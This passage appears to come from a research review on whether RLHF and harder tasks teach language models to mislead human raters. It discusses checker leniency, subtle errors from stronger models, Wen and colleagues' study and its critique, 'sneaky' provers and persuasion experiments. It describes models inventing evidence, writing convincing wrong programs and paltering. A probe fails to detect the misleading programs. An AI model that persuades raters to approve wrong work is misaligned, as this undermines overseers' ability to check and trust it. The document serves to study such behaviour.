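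AI checkers can be lenient too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, cites a test in which an AI model approved 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected only 16.2% of correct ones. Some specialised checkers err the other way, including one that approved 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A checker's leniency depends partly on how its developer built it, so over-reliance on AI can explain only some of the difference between the two studies.

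The type of task may matter just as much. The exceptions that Zhou and colleagues found were tasks where a rater could check the answer quickly, for example by crossing off letters, and difficulty does little harm in such cases. In *Variation in Verification*, every problem had a definite final answer that a checker could compare with its own. A reader can't check a reworked schedule that way and has to go through it line by line.

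Researchers could settle the matter by having people and models check the same answers and rank the questions by both kinds of difficulty. Until then, a developer can't use either study's curve to correct for false approval in its own product. It would have to measure false approval at each level of difficulty, with its own raters and tasks.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The harder-tasks explanation would be much weaker if checking stayed easy as problems got harder. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Human experts found 58% of the steps correct, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

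Twenty-nine AI checkers then judged the same steps without the experts' verdicts. A few of them show the range:

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weaker checkers accepted nearly everything, whereas in *Variation in Verification* hard problems made checkers reject more correct answers. This difference supports the idea that the type of task matters. Most of the competition problems asked for a proof or another open-ended solution, so checkers couldn't judge a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing final answers. They had to look for a flaw in the argument, and they accepted the solution if they found none.

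Pandit and colleagues also had the three answering models check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. They conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it, and that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

That comparison is a weak test, because a checker that approves every step agrees with the experts on all the correct steps, so its score as a checker equals the answerer's score as a solver. A checker beats that score if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Across all 200 solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts on about 75% of steps, well above the 58% that were correct. But it did poorly on the measure that matters for false approval, approving 439 of the 780 wrong steps.

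When Pandit and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120B reason more before its verdict, its score rose from 61 to 75 on a scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgments by a smaller model in the same family made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof requires following it step by step, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

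People can also check this kind of work, but it takes them much longer than ordinary rating. The 52 annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 to review it, even with the official solutions, mathematical software and AI tools. The raters employed by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes to assess a program. If a developer doesn't give its raters more time as tasks approach this level of difficulty, false approval can rise sharply, even when an expert with enough time could find the errors.

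### Subtler errors at the same difficulty

The experiments so far varied the question and treated the answerer's ability as a side issue. *Variation in Verification* also did the reverse, varying the answerer while keeping the questions the same. To compare fairly how often each model's errors were detected, the researchers kept only the problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once in 64 attempts. They then drew one wrong answer per problem from each model, so that every model had the same number of errors, and averaged the results over eight such draws.

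Checkers caught a much smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B on the same problems. Detection fell similarly in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker, including the two reasoning models.

The researchers attribute this to the kind of mistake that stronger models make. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. The more capable the model that wrote the answers, the fewer of its wrong answers had these obvious faults. A strong model might overlook one case near the start and then reason consistently from there, so a checker sees nothing that looks wrong.

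In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for contradictions, invented facts and omissions in chains of reasoning, and both found omissions hardest to detect. Unlike a contradiction, an omission isn't visible on the page, so a reader has to know what should have been there to notice it. In an example from *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof about a real number α into cases and left one out. The open checker Seed-OSS-36B approved the step, but the human experts noticed the missing case.

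A simpler experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) isolates the effect of plausibility by having a model check different wrong answers to the same 1,929 questions. The researchers scored the model with d′, a standard measure of how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, in which zero means guessing. The score was 5.08 for answers that belonged to a different question, 3.07 for clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 2.57 for plausible ones. Because the questions were identical, the drop came entirely from differences in the wrong answers. The score was lower still, at 1.78, for the model's own mistakes, but these came only from questions it had failed, which may have been harder.

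The fall from 68% to 17% calls for some caution. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company and may share blind spots, which would make this pair look worse than a checker and an answerer from different companies. Shared blind spots can't explain why nearly every checker showed the same trend, though. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute, since a strong model's "wrong" answer is sometimes right and the key wrong. But for such errors to explain the whole fall, about three-quarters of the keys would have to be wrong, which is hardly believable for established tests.

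The results of Pandit and colleagues only partly fit the idea that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. All three checker models caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 solved more problems completely than Gemini did. So something besides ability, perhaps the way each company trained its model, also affects how easy an error is to catch.

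Extra checking also helps less when errors are subtler. *Variation in Verification* used GPT-4o to filter out answers it marked as wrong on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The filter reduced the gap between Google's 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. It helped the smaller model more because that model's errors were easier to detect.

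Adding more checkers may not help much either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. If repeated checks are independent for any given answer, the share of wrong answers that pass all k checks is the average of αᵏ. If α is 0.5 for every wrong answer, only about 3% pass five checks. But if half of the wrong answers always pass and the other half never do, the average of α is still 0.5, and 50% pass all five. The paper argues that stronger answerers produce more of the errors that always pass. It therefore recommends measuring a checker on the answerer's own mistakes, since a checker may catch planted errors easily and still miss these. Using different models as checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same errors. According to a result cited in *Checking the Checkers*,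 nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent votes.

### What tuning may have added

A gap between approval and correctness can therefore widen at a fixed level of difficulty because the models have become more able. But *Variation in Verification* can't show that ability was the only cause. Several companies had tuned the 15 answering models to follow instructions, each in its own way. The stronger models differed from the weaker ones in size, training data and tuning.

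The decline in obvious faults doesn't settle the question, because greater skill at arithmetic and training that rewards approval would each remove the arithmetic slips that raters notice.

Zhu and colleagues offer a hint that tuning plays a part. They measured how well a model's written justifications help raters, mostly other AI models, tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification, and gave each group equal weight in the score. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, and the difference came mostly from wrong answers.

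They then followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through the stages of their training. For Tulu on grade-school mathematics problems, they looked at wrong answers that a rater had approved without seeing any reasoning. After Tulu had been trained on example answers, seeing its reasoning led raters to reject 71.7% of these. After the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the figure fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

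This comparison follows a single model, which rules out differences in size and initial training. However, the questions can differ between stages, because Zhu and colleagues scored each stage on the errors made at that stage. If preference training also taught Tulu to solve some of the easier problems, the remaining errors would come from harder ones, and the drop could again reflect difficulty. A cleaner test would change only the reward and then compare wrong answers to the same questions.

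## Experiments that change only the training

To isolate the effect of the reward, a researcher can train one model for approval and have people judge its answers to the same questions before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this, using an answer key to check accuracy, in a study they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They found that RLHF made wrong answers much more convincing without making the model more accurate. Three other researchers later found serious problems in the training, which affect how far the result generalizes to RLHF as a whole.

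### One model before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two sets of questions. In QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension, the model gets a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words), chooses between two answers, and argues for its choice. APPS contains programming problems, which the model solves in Python.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Wen and colleagues first trained each one to imitate good answers, which gave the "before" model, and then trained it with RLHF. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with a different reward:

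- Reading, task-specific reward: a reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Reading, general reward: a reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena.
- Programming: a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the "before" model's programs passed most often.

The programming reward stands in for raters who write only a few simple tests. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts, so the reward followed approval more closely than a full set of tests would have.

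Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers and ten judged the programs. Most of the reading group described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programmers were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and they never saw the same question twice.

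For each dataset, the raters judged both models' answers to 250 questions. On 200 of these, the models were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and on the other 50 only one was right. Wen and colleagues then weighted the verdicts to match how often each case occurred. They calculated false approval only on questions that both models had answered incorrectly.

| | Change in approval | False approval on both-wrong items | All mistaken verdicts |
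|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions, so nearly all of the increase in approval widened the gap between approval and correctness. Raters on the reading task were not much better than chance even before RLHF. After training with the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

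Approval rose by 6 points in that version, which understates how much the raters' judgment deteriorated. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel in the gap between approval and correctness, but both add to the share of mistaken verdicts, which rose by 15.6 points. If correctness stayed the same, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by (15.6 + 6.0) / 2, or about 11 points, and the share that were correct but rejected rose by (15.6 − 6.0) / 2, or about 5 points. In programming, by the same calculation, almost all of the change came from approved wrong answers.

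Harder questions can't explain these results, because the raters judged both models on the same questions. Greater ability is also an unlikely explanation, since the "after" model had the same size and initial training as the "before" model and solved no more of the problems. It may have become better at arguing, but that would count as learned persuasion if it gained the skill because convincing arguments earned more reward.

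With about 100 both-wrong items per dataset and one verdict on each answer, the margin of error on each rise in false approval would be around 13 points. All three rises are larger than that, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible raters or a drop in effort could explain the increase in mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the version, made more mistakes after RLHF. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes for both models. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 for those written before) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

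The wrong answers had changed. Both reading models made up evidence, but the "after" model's made-up evidence was more relevant, its arguments were more consistent, and its reasoning errors were subtler. The "after" programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, had fewer of the obvious faults that raters looked for first, and often passed the raters' own tests.

These convincing programs were not always closer to being right. In one example, the "before" program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the rater found its mistake, while the "after" program passed only 26.8% and the rater accepted it. If the model had only become more able, leaving subtler mistakes, one would expect the accepted program to pass more tests. A single example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that an error can become harder to see while the program gets worse.

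Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used such a probe to identify flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have no internal signal that marks an answer as misleading, or the probe may be picking up the wrong one. In either case, a developer can't assume that a detector built for planted deception will find persuasion that a model learned from its reward.

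### Rewarding correctness instead

Any further training of this kind might make wrong answers more convincing, whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained other versions of the models for correctness, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose in these versions, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than under the rewards that imitated raters. This supports the view that the original rise in false approval came from what the training rewarded and not from the training procedure.

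The comparison is cleaner for programming, where raters became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. In reading, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on how well the model explained it. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. Poor arguments partly explain why false approval stayed low, but they also make correct answers harder to approve.

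Rewarding a model only for correctness can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded only the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions no longer resembled human-written ones, and people with limited time had difficulty judging them.

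No one had rewarded this model for convincing anyone, so any resulting change in the gap between approval and correctness would be capability-driven drift. The direction of the drift would depend on how raters treat solutions they can't follow. Raters who give these solutions the benefit of the doubt will approve more wrong answers, and raters who distrust them will reject more correct ones.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by training two models against each other over several rounds. In each round, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that convinced the verifier. They randomly gave the prover either a helpful role, which required correct solutions, or a "sneaky" role, which required incorrect ones.

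Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The reward r(v, q) has to meet two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, a helpful prover gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one, however convincing the incorrect one is. Under the second, it gets a higher reward for a convincing correct solution than for an unconvincing one.

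Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. A single model wrote both, so a difference in general ability can't explain the opposite trends. The prover got more reward for being convincing in both roles, and the effect on raters depended on whether that reward went to right or wrong answers. In ordinary RLHF, the judge often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and a convincing wrong answer can get more reward than a plain correct one.

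The experiment also supports a step in Wen and colleagues' argument, that tricks which work on an automatic reward can also work on people. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that solutions which fooled small verifiers also tended to fool humans. But they deliberately trained the sneaky prover to mislead, so its success doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than the model Kirchner and colleagues had trained for correctness alone. They call this loss a legibility tax. Their method also needs an answer key during training, so it can't yet help with tasks where correctness is hard to establish.

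### Training without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect in the study by Wen and colleagues may come from bugs in the training. They had intended to build on the study and started by running its published code. The trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the "before" model that came with the code answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

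Chandna and colleagues traced this to the reward models not being given the story that each question was about. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they couldn't check whether evidence came from the story or the model writing the argument had made it up.

The model in training lacked most of the story too, because the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the remaining text, it judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be settled from that text. On those questions, the model in training could do little except guess and then argue for its guess.

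The accuracy figures fit this account. In the original study, the reading model answered about 52% of two-option questions correctly before RLHF and about 50% afterwards, so it was close to chance both times. This result is weak evidence about whether RLHF would have improved a model that could read the whole story.

Chandna and colleagues first used the general reward and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a model that can take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness.

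To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the story mattered. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return, so the switch to Llama 3.1 or the new instructions had been enough to remove it. In their summary, they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text, although their test shows that missing text alone doesn't always produce it.

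Their definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues reported. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, rather than falling, may still be learning to convince people. Even the repaired model was wrong 28% of the time. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so no one knows how often raters would have approved those errors. RLHF could make a model right more often and also make its mistakes more persuasive.

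The researchers retrained models in only one of the three versions, the reading task with the general reward. Each run took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and their academic budget was tight. They expect the reading task with the task-specific reward to have the same problems, because its reward model was also not given the story.

The programming version looks more reliable. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense programs that are hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The rise in false approval from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore still the strongest result in the original study. However, the programming reward was crude, because a program had to pass only two easy tests. A developer who rewards programs for passing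 a thorough set of tests should expect a smaller effect.

The raters could consult the full passage, and they approved more wrong answers after RLHF. The criticism doesn't change that result, but it raises doubt about whether the training resembled ordinary RLHF closely enough for the same thing to happen elsewhere. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding models based on human feedback gives them an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

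The critique's first version, posted in December 2025, came with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately built flawed supervision into the experiment to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They did not prompt or train the models to deceive, and nothing in the reward explicitly favoured deception. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, although they agree that the largest AI companies probably have the resources to avoid this. They also concede that people can reasonably disagree about the boundary between unintended and intended deception.

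The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model. Reading a 3,700-word passage takes about 15 minutes at normal speed, and the raters had three minutes, so they too had to judge many arguments without having read the whole text. The reply is less convincing about the model in training, because developers have no reason to ask a model about a text while withholding most of it.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, accuracy rose in reading as well, which is hard for the critics to explain. If that version used the same shortened stories, the model must have learned something from the questions it could still answer, or from clues in the wording of the options. The missing text would then have made correctness harder to learn but not impossible, and whether the model learned it would still have depended on the reward.

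### When difficulty teaches persuasion

The reading experiment is an extreme case of a common situation, in which a model can't solve its task and the judge can't check its answer. The model can then increase its reward only by making its answers look right. Hard training tasks could therefore teach a model to persuade, though the harder-tasks explanation treats learned persuasion as a separate, competing cause.

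A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a judge can check some of the training tasks and scores those answers only on whether they are correct. On the other tasks the judge can't tell, and gives a confident, well-referenced argument one point more than a bare answer. Suppose also that the model has one style for all tasks and starts out using the confident style half the time. If h is the share of tasks that the judge can't check, the confident style earns an average of h points more. Under the idealised RLHF introduced earlier, the odds of that style are multiplied by

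e^(βh)

where β is how hard the training pushes. With β at 2, the confident style rises from 50% of answers to 55% if the judge can't check a tenth of the tasks, and to 86% if the judge can't check nine-tenths. The scoring rule for an unverifiable answer is the same in both cases. Only the share of hard tasks differs.

The model would then use this style on every question, including easy ones. A developer who tested the old and new models on the same easy questions would find a higher rate of false approval in the new one and could correctly conclude that it had learned to persuade. But it would have learned to do so because the developer had trained it on harder tasks.

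Real models can vary their style from task to task, and real judges aren't divided so neatly between knowing the answer and guessing. The test in which Llama 3.1 trained without the full story also suggests that difficulty doesn't inevitably make reward and correctness diverge. So far, the evidence that hard training tasks teach persuasion is indirect, and the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

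If this effect operates, it will matter more as models improve. Developers give more capable models harder training tasks, and *Variation in Verification* found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch even on the same questions. Both changes increase the share of training answers that a judge can't check. A developer could therefore end up with a more persuasive model without changing the reward rule or the raters' instructions between releases.

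A researcher can correct for harder test questions by testing both models on the same ones. This does not remove the effect of harder training questions, because that effect is now part of how the model behaves. The effect should stay in the results, since the persuasion it produces is real and will mislead users.

Developers could give judges better tools or more time, leave out training tasks that the model can't solve and the judge can't check, or reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. Chandna and colleagues note that anyone preparing training data would normally make sure that the model and the reward model have enough information. Supplying the rest of a story is easy, but supplying the knowledge needed to judge a new research result is much harder.

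A direct test would vary only the missing information in training. One could train four copies of a model, giving the full story to both the model and the judge, only the model, only the judge, or neither. Human raters would then evaluate the copies' wrong answers to the same questions. Chandna and colleagues removed the story from both at once, so we can't tell from their results whether the model's ignorance or the judge's matters more. This test would not measure the effect of greater capability, which requires a different set of four models that vary in both ability and reward.

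### Size and training in political persuasion

Raters who approve wrong answers have been persuaded by a model, as have people whose political opinions change after they talk to one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the second group in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their experiments were much larger than those of Wen and colleagues and compared the effect of a model's size with the effect of its post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text.

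Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group, on a 100-point scale.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. Among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, the gain was 1.83 points, so greater capability can make a model more persuasive even when the reward stays the same.

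Post-training could make a bigger difference than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they assumed were the same size and differed only in post-training. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. According to the overall trend, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from size alone. Among models with companies' own post-training, they found no reliable effect of size, probably because differences in post-training obscured it.

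OpenAI's methods are private, so we can't tell from the comparison which part of the newer version's training made it more persuasive. The researchers' experiments with open models are more informative. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, had the language model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points on average. It raised the small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to copy successful conversations had no significant effect.

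Unlike RLHF, choosing the best of 12 replies doesn't change the model, but it similarly favours whatever the reward model scores highly. The benefit was smaller for companies' models, averaging 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more similar replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

Persuasion seemed to depend largely on how much information a model supplied. The most successful of eight instructions told the model to provide facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Similarly, in the reading experiment, the "after" model supported its wrong answers with more convincing evidence.

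The parallel is limited because the researchers told their models to persuade, while Wen and colleagues asked theirs to answer questions. Participants also weren't asked to approve or reject answers, and a change of political opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, so these results can't be converted into a false approval rate. They do make it harder to assume that a newer model is more convincing simply because it is more capable, since two models of about the same size can differ in persuasiveness by more than we would expect from a tenfold increase in computation.

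### Other tests of training for approval

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to the original study. It also compares a model before and after RLHF, and it counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, all four kinds became substantially more common.

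This adds to the evidence that the same training can raise satisfaction and make answers less honest. But an answer can contain empty rhetoric and still be right. The experiment didn't measure how often people approved wrong answers before and after training, so it doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' main result.

The source of the feedback may also matter. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* found that training on feedback from a model's own users reliably led to manipulation and deception in realistic settings. Chandna and colleagues consider this a different problem from training on the ratings of hired annotators. A user who likes a flattering reply may reward it directly, while an annotator has instructions and no personal stake in the conversation. A developer that starts using thumbs-up clicks between two releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o,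 has therefore changed the reward, even if it still calls its method learning from human feedback.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that unclear concepts, fragile datasets, weak experimental design and too few causal tests lead researchers to read too much into models' behaviour. Fluri co-wrote both this paper and the critique of Wen and colleagues, so the two are not independent. Still, the reading experiment illustrates the concern well. It had a sound before-and-after design and real raters, but a setting in the training code that the main text didn't mention changed what the comparison could show.

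No one seems to have published a repeat of the human study with the training problems fixed. Chandna and colleagues have released their code, and the remaining work would be modest. Researchers would collect wrong answers from the repaired model before and after RLHF, choose questions that it got wrong both times, and pay a few dozen raters to judge the answers. If false approval still rose by about 20 points, missing text could no longer explain the result. If it barely changed, the original reading result would mainly show the danger of training on questions that a model can't answer.

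## Comparing releases with difficulty held fixed

A developer can use any of four designs to test whether raters have become easier to fool. Each removes a source of confusion that the previous one leaves in place, but requires more data or stronger assumptions.

### Reweighting to a standard mix

The cheapest design uses ratings that the developer already has. The developer sorts the items into difficulty levels, calculates the gap between approval and correctness at each level, and averages the levels with the same weights for both releases. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. An invented example:

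| | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are hard | 20% | 50% |
| Gap on easy items | 2 points | 2 points |
| Gap on hard items | 15 points | 19 points |
| Overall gap | 4.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Overall gap if half the items were hard | 8.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Overall gap if a fifth of the items were hard | 4.6 points | 5.4 points |

The overall gap grew by 5.9 points. If hard items make up half of each release's items, the gap grows by only 2 points, and if they make up a fifth, by 0.8. The gap differs between the releases only on hard items, so its growth depends on how much weight those items get. A developer should therefore choose the weights before seeing the ratings and also publish the gap at each difficulty level.

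Reweighting assumes that the items within a level were equally difficult in both periods, which is doubtful for a category as broad as Arena's hard prompts. Finer levels would help but leave fewer items in each. If the older release answered only 20 hard items, one changed verdict moves its gap on those items by 5 percentage points, and its reweighted gap by 2.5 if hard items carry half the weight. The same person or model also has to sort the items from both periods.

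### Giving every release the same items

If every release answers the same items, there is no need to sort them into difficulty levels, because neither the mix of levels nor the difficulty within a level can change between releases. Raters judge the answers without knowing which release wrote them.

This comparison assumes that the newer release has not seen the answers in training, and that assumption becomes less likely to hold with time. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, no one had made public. One solution appeared in print soon after they finished. If a later model has memorised it, that item does not measure how the model handles a problem it has to work out.

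A fixed set is enough to show whether the overall gap has grown. The false approval rate can still mislead. Suppose raters miss 20% of errors on items that are easy to check and 60% on items that are hard to check, whichever release wrote the answer. On the same 100 items:

| | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, easy to check | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong answers, hard to check | 30 | 25 |
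| Wrong answers approved | 24 | 16 |
| False approval rate | 40% | 53% |

At a given difficulty, raters are no more likely to approve a wrong answer from the newer release than one from the older release, and they approve a third fewer wrong answers in total. The false approval rate still rises by 13 points because the newer release correctly answers most of the items on which raters would have caught its errors.

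### Both-wrong items and what they cost

Comparing false approval only on items that both releases got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, removes this problem. The cost is in finding enough of them. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it if it is real) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers that raters must judge for each release is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

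For a rise from 42% to 52%, n is about 390. If each release errs on 10% of items, independently of the other, both are wrong on 1%. The developer then needs about 39,000 items to find 390 that both got wrong. Raters need to see only those 390, since an automatic check can find the errors, but someone has to write 39,000 questions with reliable answers.

Errors are not independent, fortunately for this design. If the releases err on shares e₁ and e₂ of items and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both get wrong is

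e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured these correlations among 15 current models. They averaged 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two releases each err on 10% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.46, both are wrong on 5.2% of items, and about 7,500 items would be enough. At 0.38, it would take about 8,800. On the easier tests, errors were more correlated within a company's model family (0.53) than across families, so a developer comparing its own releases should need fewer items.

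For a longer series of releases, the developer has to measure how often all of them fail together, because Chen proves that this rate can't be determined from correlations between pairs. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of problems. That was about two and a half times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, but the result is based on only 17 problems.

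Correlated errors can't make the design workable once the newer release hardly ever errs, because the number of items both releases get wrong can't exceed the number the better one gets wrong. In the physics test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 1 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 4, including the same one. At that rate, finding 390 items that both get wrong would require 19,500 research problems, and a typical one takes a world expert up to a day to solve.

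Items that both releases got wrong are also unusual, because they are the hardest few per cent of the set and some are peculiar. The physics problem that no agent solved asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution relied partly on a play on the terms in the prompt. A rise in false approval on such items may not extend to the ordinary mistakes that users encounter. A developer should report the false-approval rate on these items next to the rate on items that only one release got wrong.

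More attempts per item would enlarge the pool of items that both releases get wrong at least once. Suppose each release gets an item wrong in 5% of its attempts. They will rarely both fail on a single attempt, but over 64 attempts there is a 93% chance that both fail at least once. *Variation in Verification* used repeated attempts in this way. The extra items are less extreme, but users would seldom see the errors on them, so the analysis should give them less weight.

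Two releases also often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. Shared mistakes allow a clean comparison because raters see the same wrong answer twice, and only the argument for it differs.

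### A regression with item and rater effects

The strongest of the four designs keeps the fixed items but uses every wrong answer, including those to items that only one release missed. It estimates the effects of the release, the item and the rater together. Let P be the probability that rater r approves a wrong answer to item i. Then

log[P / (1 − P)] = μ + βN + uᵢ + vᵣ

N is 1 for the newer release and 0 for the older one. The item effect uᵢ is higher for items whose errors are easy to miss, and the rater effect vᵣ is higher for lenient raters. The constant μ sets the overall level, and β is the change due to the release. If a rater has a 42% chance of approving the older release's wrong answer to an item, a β of 0.4 raises the chance to 52% for a wrong answer from the newer release.

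Pairing answers by question also reduces the number of items the regression needs. When raters judge two wrong answers to the same question, their verdicts tend to agree because some questions make any error easy to miss. If the correlation between those verdicts is 0.3, the developer needs about 270 items that both releases answered wrong, instead of 390.

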